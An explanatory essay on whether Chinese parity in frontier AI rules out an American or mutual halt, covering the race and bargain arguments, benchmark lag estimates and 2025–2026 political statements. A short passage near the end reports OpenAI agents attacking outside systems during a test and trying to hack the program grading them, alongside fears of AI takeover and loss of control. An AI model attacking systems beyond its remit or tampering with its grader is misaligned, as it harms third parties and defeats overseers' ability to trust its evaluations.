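# Does Chinese Parity in AI Rule Out a Halt? The US–China Capability Gap and the Case for Stopping

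## What does it mean to say that parity rules out a halt?

Most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, come from the United States and China. For several years observers assumed that American companies were comfortably ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that matched one of the best American models on several hard tests. Since then, many people have argued that the two countries are too close for the United States to stop developing frontier models on its own. Others argue that this closeness gives both countries good reason to stop together, since either could fall behind. People disagree partly about the size of the gap, but much of the disagreement comes from using the word "stop" to mean different things.

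### What a halt would stop

A halt is a stop to the development of more capable frontier models, while existing models stay in use. Newspapers and campaigners often call this a "pause". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means setting its parameters before anyone uses it. Their draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. They estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so under the draft DeepSeek could keep serving R1 but could not train a successor on the same scale.

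A ceiling on computation would become less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors could police such a rule, draws the same boundary for companies, which would give up frontier capabilities research but could still serve their existing models.

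Pacing is milder than a halt. It means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, without stopping. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). The signatories wanted an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. If one country paces alone, a rival at full speed gains on it, but more slowly than if it had halted.

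### One country or both

A halt is unilateral if one country stops while its rival continues, and mutual if the United States and China both stop, each on condition that the other does. People often confuse the two. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes talks with Beijing about a bilateral agreement, and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally.

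This is a caricature, but people do confuse a unilateral halt with a mutual one, and the difference matters because some of the best-known proposals are for a mutual halt. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that might last decades, reject a purely American one because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Anthropic's chief executive also supports a freeze only if it is verifiable and includes China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

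A halt can also fall between unilateral and mutual. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends conditional pauses, in which a company stops first and resumes training if the others do not follow. Irving is writing about companies, but a government could try the same thing. Its halt would start as unilateral, then either become mutual or end. How much the government loses by trying this depends on how much the rival catches up during the halt.

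### What happened in January 2025

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had shown a model of this type, o1, the previous September. At the time, many observers assumed that OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's, as Ball (2025) recalled in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*.

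DeepSeek (2025) announced "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", but the detailed scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) are more uneven. The paper uses OpenAI's own reported figures for o1, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | What it covers | R1 (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
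| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | practical coding | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was level in mathematics and contest programming, a little behind in science, and a long way behind in recalling facts.

The price got at least as much attention as the scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. It said that training R1's base model cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A common estimate for OpenAI's older GPT-4 was $79 million. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cautions that DeepSeek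 mostly reported these savings itself and that later analysts doubted them.

Investors were alarmed anyway, and between 24 and 27 January the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent and the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3 per cent. Taboga does not attribute the whole drop to R1, because companies were reporting earnings in the same days, and traces part of the reaction to the model's low cost, since chipmakers will sell fewer chips if a strong model needs so little computation. Huw Roberts, in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, also saw fear of Chinese competition as a cause. The sell-off is poor evidence that China had drawn level, since a cheap model that was merely good could have produced much of it.

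On 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced, and the phrase stuck. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 persuaded many Americans that they had fallen behind in space. The comparison therefore suggests that the United States had been overtaken, which is a stronger claim than parity. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* declared a Chinese model "now as good as the leading U.S. AI models". Others disagreed within days. Ball's answer to whether America's lead had evaporated was "a decisive no", and Roberts found little sign that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI.

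Alibaba's Qwen models then gave Chinese AI a very wide reach. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by mid-August, fewer than the 3 billion that Alibaba claims. Google's models had 418 million, according to Fortune (2026). Downloads show how widely developers use a model, but they are weak evidence of how close it is to the frontier.

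### Lag and parity

The gap is usually expressed as a lag, the number of months since the leading country first had a model as capable as the follower's best one today. For R1, the lag depended on the task. In competition mathematics it was about a month, since the version of o1 in the table is dated 17 December 2024. In recalling facts it was at least eight months, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, had already scored 38.2 on SimpleQA. Both figures compare public models. OpenAI had by then announced o1's successor, o3, but had not released it, and counting unreleased models would have made the lag longer.

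Rough parity means a lag so short, or a score difference so small, that neither side can count on staying ahead. It therefore depends on each side's prospects as well as today's scores. If two countries scored the same on every test but one had far more chips for the next generation of models, it would be odd to call that parity in the sense relevant to these arguments.

### The race argument

The case against an American halt has three premises and a conclusion.

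1. China's frontier models are level with America's, or nearly so.
2. Whichever country leads in frontier AI gains a decisive advantage over the other.
3. China would not stop if the United States did.
4. Therefore an American halt would hand China the lead, and the advantage with it.

The conclusion applies only to a unilateral halt. For it to apply to a mutual halt, the third premise would have to be that China would refuse or break an agreement that also bound the United States. That may be true, but it is a claim about Chinese policy that test scores can't establish.

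Strictly, the argument does not need parity either, because a long enough unilateral halt would lose any lead. Suppose China would take six months to catch up if the United States stopped, and would carry on at the same speed afterwards. A three-month American halt would use up half the lead, and a twelve-month halt would put China six months ahead. If China needed two years instead, the United States could stop for one year and still be ahead, but not for three. Parity matters because it brings the time the United States could stop without falling behind close to zero.

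The first two premises are also in tension. If DeepSeek could get close so quickly, being first may not be worth much. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations made roughly this point in the week of the sell-off, telling Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, that American companies were still ahead but that "first-mover advantages for this generation of AI models may be limited". A defender of the argument can reply that a later generation will be different. Scher and colleagues describe how, once AI systems do AI research themselves, each improvement could speed up the next, and progress to far-superhuman AI might take months or a few years. In that case even a short lead could compound before anyone caught up. The race argument probably depends most on whether leads compound or disappear, and R1 is evidence only about the kind of AI that existed in early 2025.

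### The bargain argument

The case for stopping together uses parity as a reason to halt.

1. At rough parity, either country may lose the race.
2. Each fears losing more than it values winning.
3. So each would prefer a mutual halt to a race.
4. Neither will keep to a halt unless it can check that the other is doing so.
5. Therefore, if each can check the other, both gain from stopping together.

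To illustrate the first three steps with invented numbers, suppose that coming first is worth 1 to each country, coming second is worth −2, and a mutual halt is worth 0. At even odds, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 to each, so both do better by stopping. If the United States instead has a 90 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to it, and it would rather race. So this argument, unlike the race argument, works only if the two countries really are close to parity and the leader believes they are. It also depends on the second premise, because a government that wanted to win exactly as much as it feared losing would be indifferent at even odds, and one that wanted to win more than it feared losing would race.

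The sum also treats a halt as a draw, which is reasonable only if the halt leaves the two countries roughly level. China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, as Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

The fourth premise is needed because a government can want a mutual halt without trusting the other side to keep to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies, but it fits governments as well. Each may do better by carrying on whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

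One reason for a mutual halt does not depend on parity. Scher and colleagues want one mainly because they fear that AI will escape human control, in which case the country that finishes first would lose along with everyone else. A government that shared this fear would have reason to seek a mutual halt whether its lead was two months or two years.

### What would make parity a marker

In this debate, a marker is an observable event that people treat as the point after which a halt is no longer achievable. To say that parity rules out a halt is to treat parity as a marker. This is correct only if a halt is achievable before parity and not after it.

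The claim that parity rules out a halt implies that a halt was achievable before parity. If the United States would never have stopped in 2023, when its lead was longer, then R1 did not make a halt less achievable. "Achievable" can mean that a halt would work or that governments would agree to it, and Scher and colleagues treat these separately. In November 2025, ten months after R1, they judged that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will to adopt it did not exist. Someone who thinks parity ruled out a halt would need to show that the political will had existed earlier, or was developing, and that Chinese progress ended it.

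For parity to rule out a halt, it has to last. In January 2025 Ball thought that newer American chips, which export controls kept from China, could widen the gap again. If the lag can shrink to a month and then grow back to a year, a halt that parity made impossible might become possible again. Parity can also be hard to observe, since R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was far behind it in recalling facts on the same day.

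The test also has to be run separately for each kind of halt, since parity could make a unilateral halt infeasible while leaving a mutual one as feasible as before, or more so. Other changes could also rule out a halt. Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of AI hardware, looser bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and rapid feedback loops in AI research could each make a halt impossible to verify, whatever the gap between the two countries. If one of those changes arrived at about the same time as parity, it would be easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

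## How far behind are Chinese models?

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg, put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind the best American ones. In November a newspaper reported that researchers at DeepSeek thought their own company was roughly three to six months behind. Both figures could be right about the same models, although only the first sounds like parity. The case for a halt depends on how long a country could stop, so the gap has to be measured in months, but several of the best-known figures are percentages.

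### Gaps in scores

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fits the scores on LiveBench, which ranks models on how well they handle questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The difference of 2.3 points is just under 3 per cent of Anthropic's score. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and Chinese models took three of the top fifteen places.

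By this measure the gap has narrowed quickly. It fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to about 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. In June it was 6 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who wrote the October report, thinks this casts doubt on how long the American lead can last, though he also warned that such rankings change.

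Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found an even smaller gap several months earlier. As of March, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead, and Stanford described the gap as "effectively closed". China Daily reports that models from the two countries had swapped places at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025. But two months after Stanford's March figure, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent, about three times as large. The difference suggests that neither percentage is a very stable measure of how close the countries are.

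### Gaps in months

Some estimates in months are the opinions of well-placed people. In October 2026, DeepSeek's researchers thought the lag could grow to nine months if American companies completely cut off distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that China's AI industry trailed by six to eighteen months, as Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates three to twelve months in a report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told an interviewer that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and about two to three months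 since.

These people are probably not all estimating the same thing. Liang described a whole industry and blamed a shortage of computing power, while Zhang equated two or three months with one generation of models. The measured lags are easier to compare because each is based on test results.

The longest series of estimates of the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and measures the time since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Through the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023, and never fell below four months.

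The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) tested that model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer model, from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed about as well as an American model that was six months old.

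Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has looked at hacking ability alone. It compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose makers keep the parameters private, and found that the gap had narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The open models in that comparison were both Chinese. The most recent measurement in the table below is for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July 2026. It comes from a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

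| Reported | Evaluator | Chinese model | American models it matched | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | scaling01, on Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in Clark; hacking only | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | closed models of similar skill | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 |
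| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | the best on each day | the best on each day | 7 on average |

Four evaluators using different tests estimate that the Chinese models of 2026 are four to eight months behind US models. These estimates are not fully independent, since the evaluators share some benchmarks and scaling01 uses Epoch's method.

### How 3 per cent can be six months

The gap between two models' percentage scores shrinks when the test is easy. CAISI uses a statistical model from educational testing, item response theory, in which each AI model has a capability θ and each question has a difficulty δ. The probability of a right answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each one-unit increase in capability multiplies the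 odds of a right answer by the same factor, whatever the question.

CAISI scales the result so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that comparison, 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12 to 1, which is a 92 per cent success rate. If DeepSeek's model solves an easier task 95 per cent of the time, its odds are 19 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 228 to 1, or 99.6 per cent. The difference in capability is the same in both cases, but the difference in scores falls from 42 percentage points to less than five.

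CAISI's actual results look much like this. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. On a set of hard hacking challenges, the scores were 71 and 32 per cent respectively. The more an average relies on tests that the best models have nearly solved, the closer the two countries will therefore look.

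The lag in months depends on both the gap in scores and how quickly the leader has been improving. If the leader gains one point a month, a six-point gap is a six-month lag, even though six points may be a small percentage of the total score.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an earlier model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scores 158.2. The gap is 6.6 points, or 4 per cent of GPT-5.5's score.

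Epoch's rule converts the gap in scores into months. With the one-point tolerance, an American model counts as no better than Kimi K2.6 if it scores 152.6 or less. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is within that limit at 150.0, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, exceeds it at 153.5. The last day on which the American frontier was no better than Kimi K2.6 was therefore 17 November 2025, so the model was five months behind when Moonshot released it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, previewed on the same day as Kimi K2.6 with a score of 150.2, was also five months behind.

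The 4 per cent figure, however, means very little. If Epoch added 1,000 to every score on its index, the gap would fall to 0.6 per cent, even though the models and the lag would be unchanged.

Measuring the gap in months is also problematic, because progress is uneven. The American frontier rose 8.2 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that average speed, a gap of 6.6 points would be a lag of nearly seven months instead of five. But the frontier hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025, then gained almost eight points by early March. This also explains why Epoch AI finds that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points but only four months, even though OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about as many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

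The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the lag would be more than eight months, and at the top, the model would be level with GPT-5.5. The range probably overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because some of the error is likely to shift all the scores together. Still, a lag of five months on this index does not rule out a true lag of four or seven.

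### Kimi K3 and its maker's tests

Kimi K3 revived the claim that China had caught up. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those three models were between one and seven weeks old, so on these results the lag would be very short, at least behind OpenAI.

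The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 cover either vision or agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using software. None covers hacking, biology or chemistry, and none is a serious mathematics test. Some of the eight coding benchmarks are demanding, and scaling01 accepts that Kimi K3's coding is comparable to the American frontier. Other people's tests support part of this. Kimi K3 came first in a contest to design attractive web pages, and it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

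Broader indexes give different estimates of how much this narrowed the gap. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. scaling01 converted the index's scores into a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on Epoch's index, based on early results from Epoch and some from Moonshot. That score gave the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months in the table. Fitting smooth trend lines to each country's models, instead of comparing neighbouring releases, raised the two lags to 2.9 and 6.1 months. The longest of these estimates for Kimi K3 is about five times the shortest.

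Most of the variation comes from what the indexes measure. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, according to scaling01, who describes the result as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Epoch's index accounts for the difficulty of each test, and hard mathematics lowered Kimi K3's score. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. An index like Epoch's seems more relevant to a debate about national advantage, since the fear is about the hardest tasks the strongest models can do, though an economist might reasonably prefer one like Artificial Analysis's.

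Government testers found a larger gap in hacking. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) asked models to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved full control, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The tests were few and covered only hacking. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

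In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model to be at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six months, and suspected that it does better on benchmarks than in practice.

The developers of the two Chinese models before it had also reported smaller gaps than CAISI found. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8, which was three weeks old. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall, and it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8.

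None of this requires cheating, since companies everywhere publish results from the tests they do well on, and they can train for public tests in a way they can't for unpublished ones. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw how DeepSeek's model did on them, which rules out choosing tests because the model scored badly. CAISI is still an agency of a government with an interest in the answer, but its results deserve less suspicion because UK AISI and Epoch found lags in the same range.

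The field has changed since July. The 3 per cent figure comes from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and some models from Alibaba's Qwen series, Z.ai and Moonshot score higher than DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis's tests, according to China Daily. Z.ai then released GLM-5.4, an interim model, in late November.

### What public scores leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger ones. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index. Kimi K3 came out almost five months after Anthropic's staff had Mythos, and its score is more than five points below that estimate. When CAISI tested Mythos Preview alongside GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent on PortBench, nearly twice the Chinese model's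 score.

As with R1, counting unreleased models would lengthen the lag, but not by the full six weeks if Chinese companies hold models back for as long. Chinese companies also have unreleased models. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may not do so until 2027. scaling01 suspects that American companies spend longer on safety testing and that this could add about a month to the real gap, but nobody outside the companies can check.

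Scores are also a poor measure of compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. American companies have more compute. They use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance, according to Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cited by ChinaTechNews.com.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, but this is becoming harder. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required an export licence when a Chinese company uses a large overseas cluster, roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, The News International reports. In China, developers lose time adapting their models to domestic chips that run different software, according to Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government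 research academy.

In Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores within a point of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released five months earlier. Epoch estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's model and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's, though it marks the second number as speculative. If that number is roughly right, DeepSeek matched Grok 4 with about 1 per cent of the computation.

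That could mean compute matters less than people think. It could also mean that following takes less compute than leading, because a follower can copy methods that others have already discovered. Liang's view that compute is the main thing holding China back fits the second explanation better, and he is unusually well placed to know. Compute also matters after training. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, that country would be stronger, and its advantage would matter most if AI systems were doing the research.

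### Which kinds of parity the evidence supports

Chinese models nearly match American ones in much everyday work, including a good deal of coding, and on tests that the best models have almost solved. They are also popular. China Daily reports that in the month to early October 2026, V4.1 Flash handled more text than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. If "parity" means that a business could switch to a Chinese model without losing much, the claim is probably right for many businesses.

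The measurements don't support the claim that Chinese models equal the best American ones. Independent measurements put the Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 four to eight months behind, with the largest shortfalls on hacking and on software tests that the companies could not have prepared for. DeepSeek's own estimate in October was three to six months, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed a little since the summer. American companies still have the advantage in compute.

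It is harder to say whether the countries are at rough parity, where neither can count on staying ahead. The lag is shorter than it was in 2024, and scaling01's trend lines show China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's index, the same method produces lines that never cross. Both projections are risky because they extend a trend for a year or more. Mowshowitz thinks that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag represents a larger gap than it used to.

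Under the race argument, a lag of four to eight months would leave some room for a short American halt, if China would need about that long to catch up. The bargain argument works only if the leader thinks its chances are close to even. An American government that looked only at LiveBench might think so, but one that looked at Mythos Preview and American companies' chip supply could easily conclude that it was winning.

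## Who has argued that Chinese progress rules out an American halt?

People have cited China as a reason not to halt AI development since 2023, but with very different assumptions about the capability gap. In 2023, many observers thought Chinese companies were years behind. In January 2025, when people made the argument again, DeepSeek's R1 seemed to have closed the gap. In September 2026, President Trump put the American lead at about a year, and three days later he dismissed calls to slow AI development because he wanted to keep that lead.

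### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and 1,300 others signed it, according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). The pause was meant to "include all key actors", so it was closer to a mutual halt than a unilateral one.

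Several prominent opponents answered as if only America would stop. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". The investor Bill Ackman wrote that a pause would give "the bad guys six more months to catch up". At a Senate hearing that May, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted to regulate AI, also rejected a pause because America's adversaries were moving ahead.

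Ackman's wording implies that America was in front. Schmidt thought so too, and in May 2024 he put the lead at two or three years. If it was about that long in 2023, a six-month halt would have shortened the American lead but still left it at eighteen months or more, provided that China did not speed up. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs in June 2023 that Chinese language models were well behind American ones, and that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI at home.

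Some arguments against the pause did not involve China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the pause "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### After R1

On 27 January 2025 Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, which he said had to concentrate on competing to win. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote the same day that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also concluded that the United States had to move faster.

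Nobody in this exchange was proposing a halt. The main requirement Biden's order had placed on developers of the largest models was to report their safety tests to the government, so the argument about China was already being used against much milder measures.

Amodei instead used R1 to argue for lengthening the American lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same week, he denied that DeepSeek had caught up. He thought its V3 model, on which R1 was built, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He expected the best models to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. If export controls kept those chips from China, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such models, and because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That last claim is the second premise of the race argument.

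Anthropic kept to this position. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for the company that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap, implying that the United States was still ahead.

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know". He worried that China might not pause as well, and that Americans would then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. That worry concerns the race argument's third premise, whether China would stop, and it leaves room for a mutual halt. Vance did not say in that answer how far ahead either country was, but the following month Sacks said that China was perhaps three to six months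 behind.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 largely avoided the objection about China because they asked for international tools. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts over 1,300 signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, counts 1,134, presumably because people went on signing. Building tools for slowing down together makes sense whichever country is ahead, although a government would probably want to know the size of the gap before using them.

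Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face and other organisations during a test. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. In the second week of September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

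Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that AI had started to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He said explicitly that he was not asking for a halt.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

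*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would let it dominate them militarily.

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The best Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 were only four to eight months behind the American ones. On those figures, America could not gain a full year by slowing down alone unless its lead first grew. This may be why Amodei combines pacing with tighter chip controls and an attempt to get China to take part.

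Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, and Musk agreed with the call. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also backed it by that evening. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

### Trump's refusal

On 10 September reporters asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. He said that he was not, but that he was concerned about what would happen if America did not win. He said of the lead over China, "I would say a year", and he considered that a lot.

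On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he allowed that guardrails were possible, but said of the American lead, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". The next day he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026).

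Trump's figure does not support his refusal very well. If the United States leads by a year, Amodei's rule would let it slow down by up to a year in total without falling behind. Anyone who rejects pacing on those terms needs a reason beyond the chance that China might win, either that a shorter lead is itself a serious loss or that nobody could control how much of the lead the country gave up. Both reasons are coherent, but neither depends on parity.

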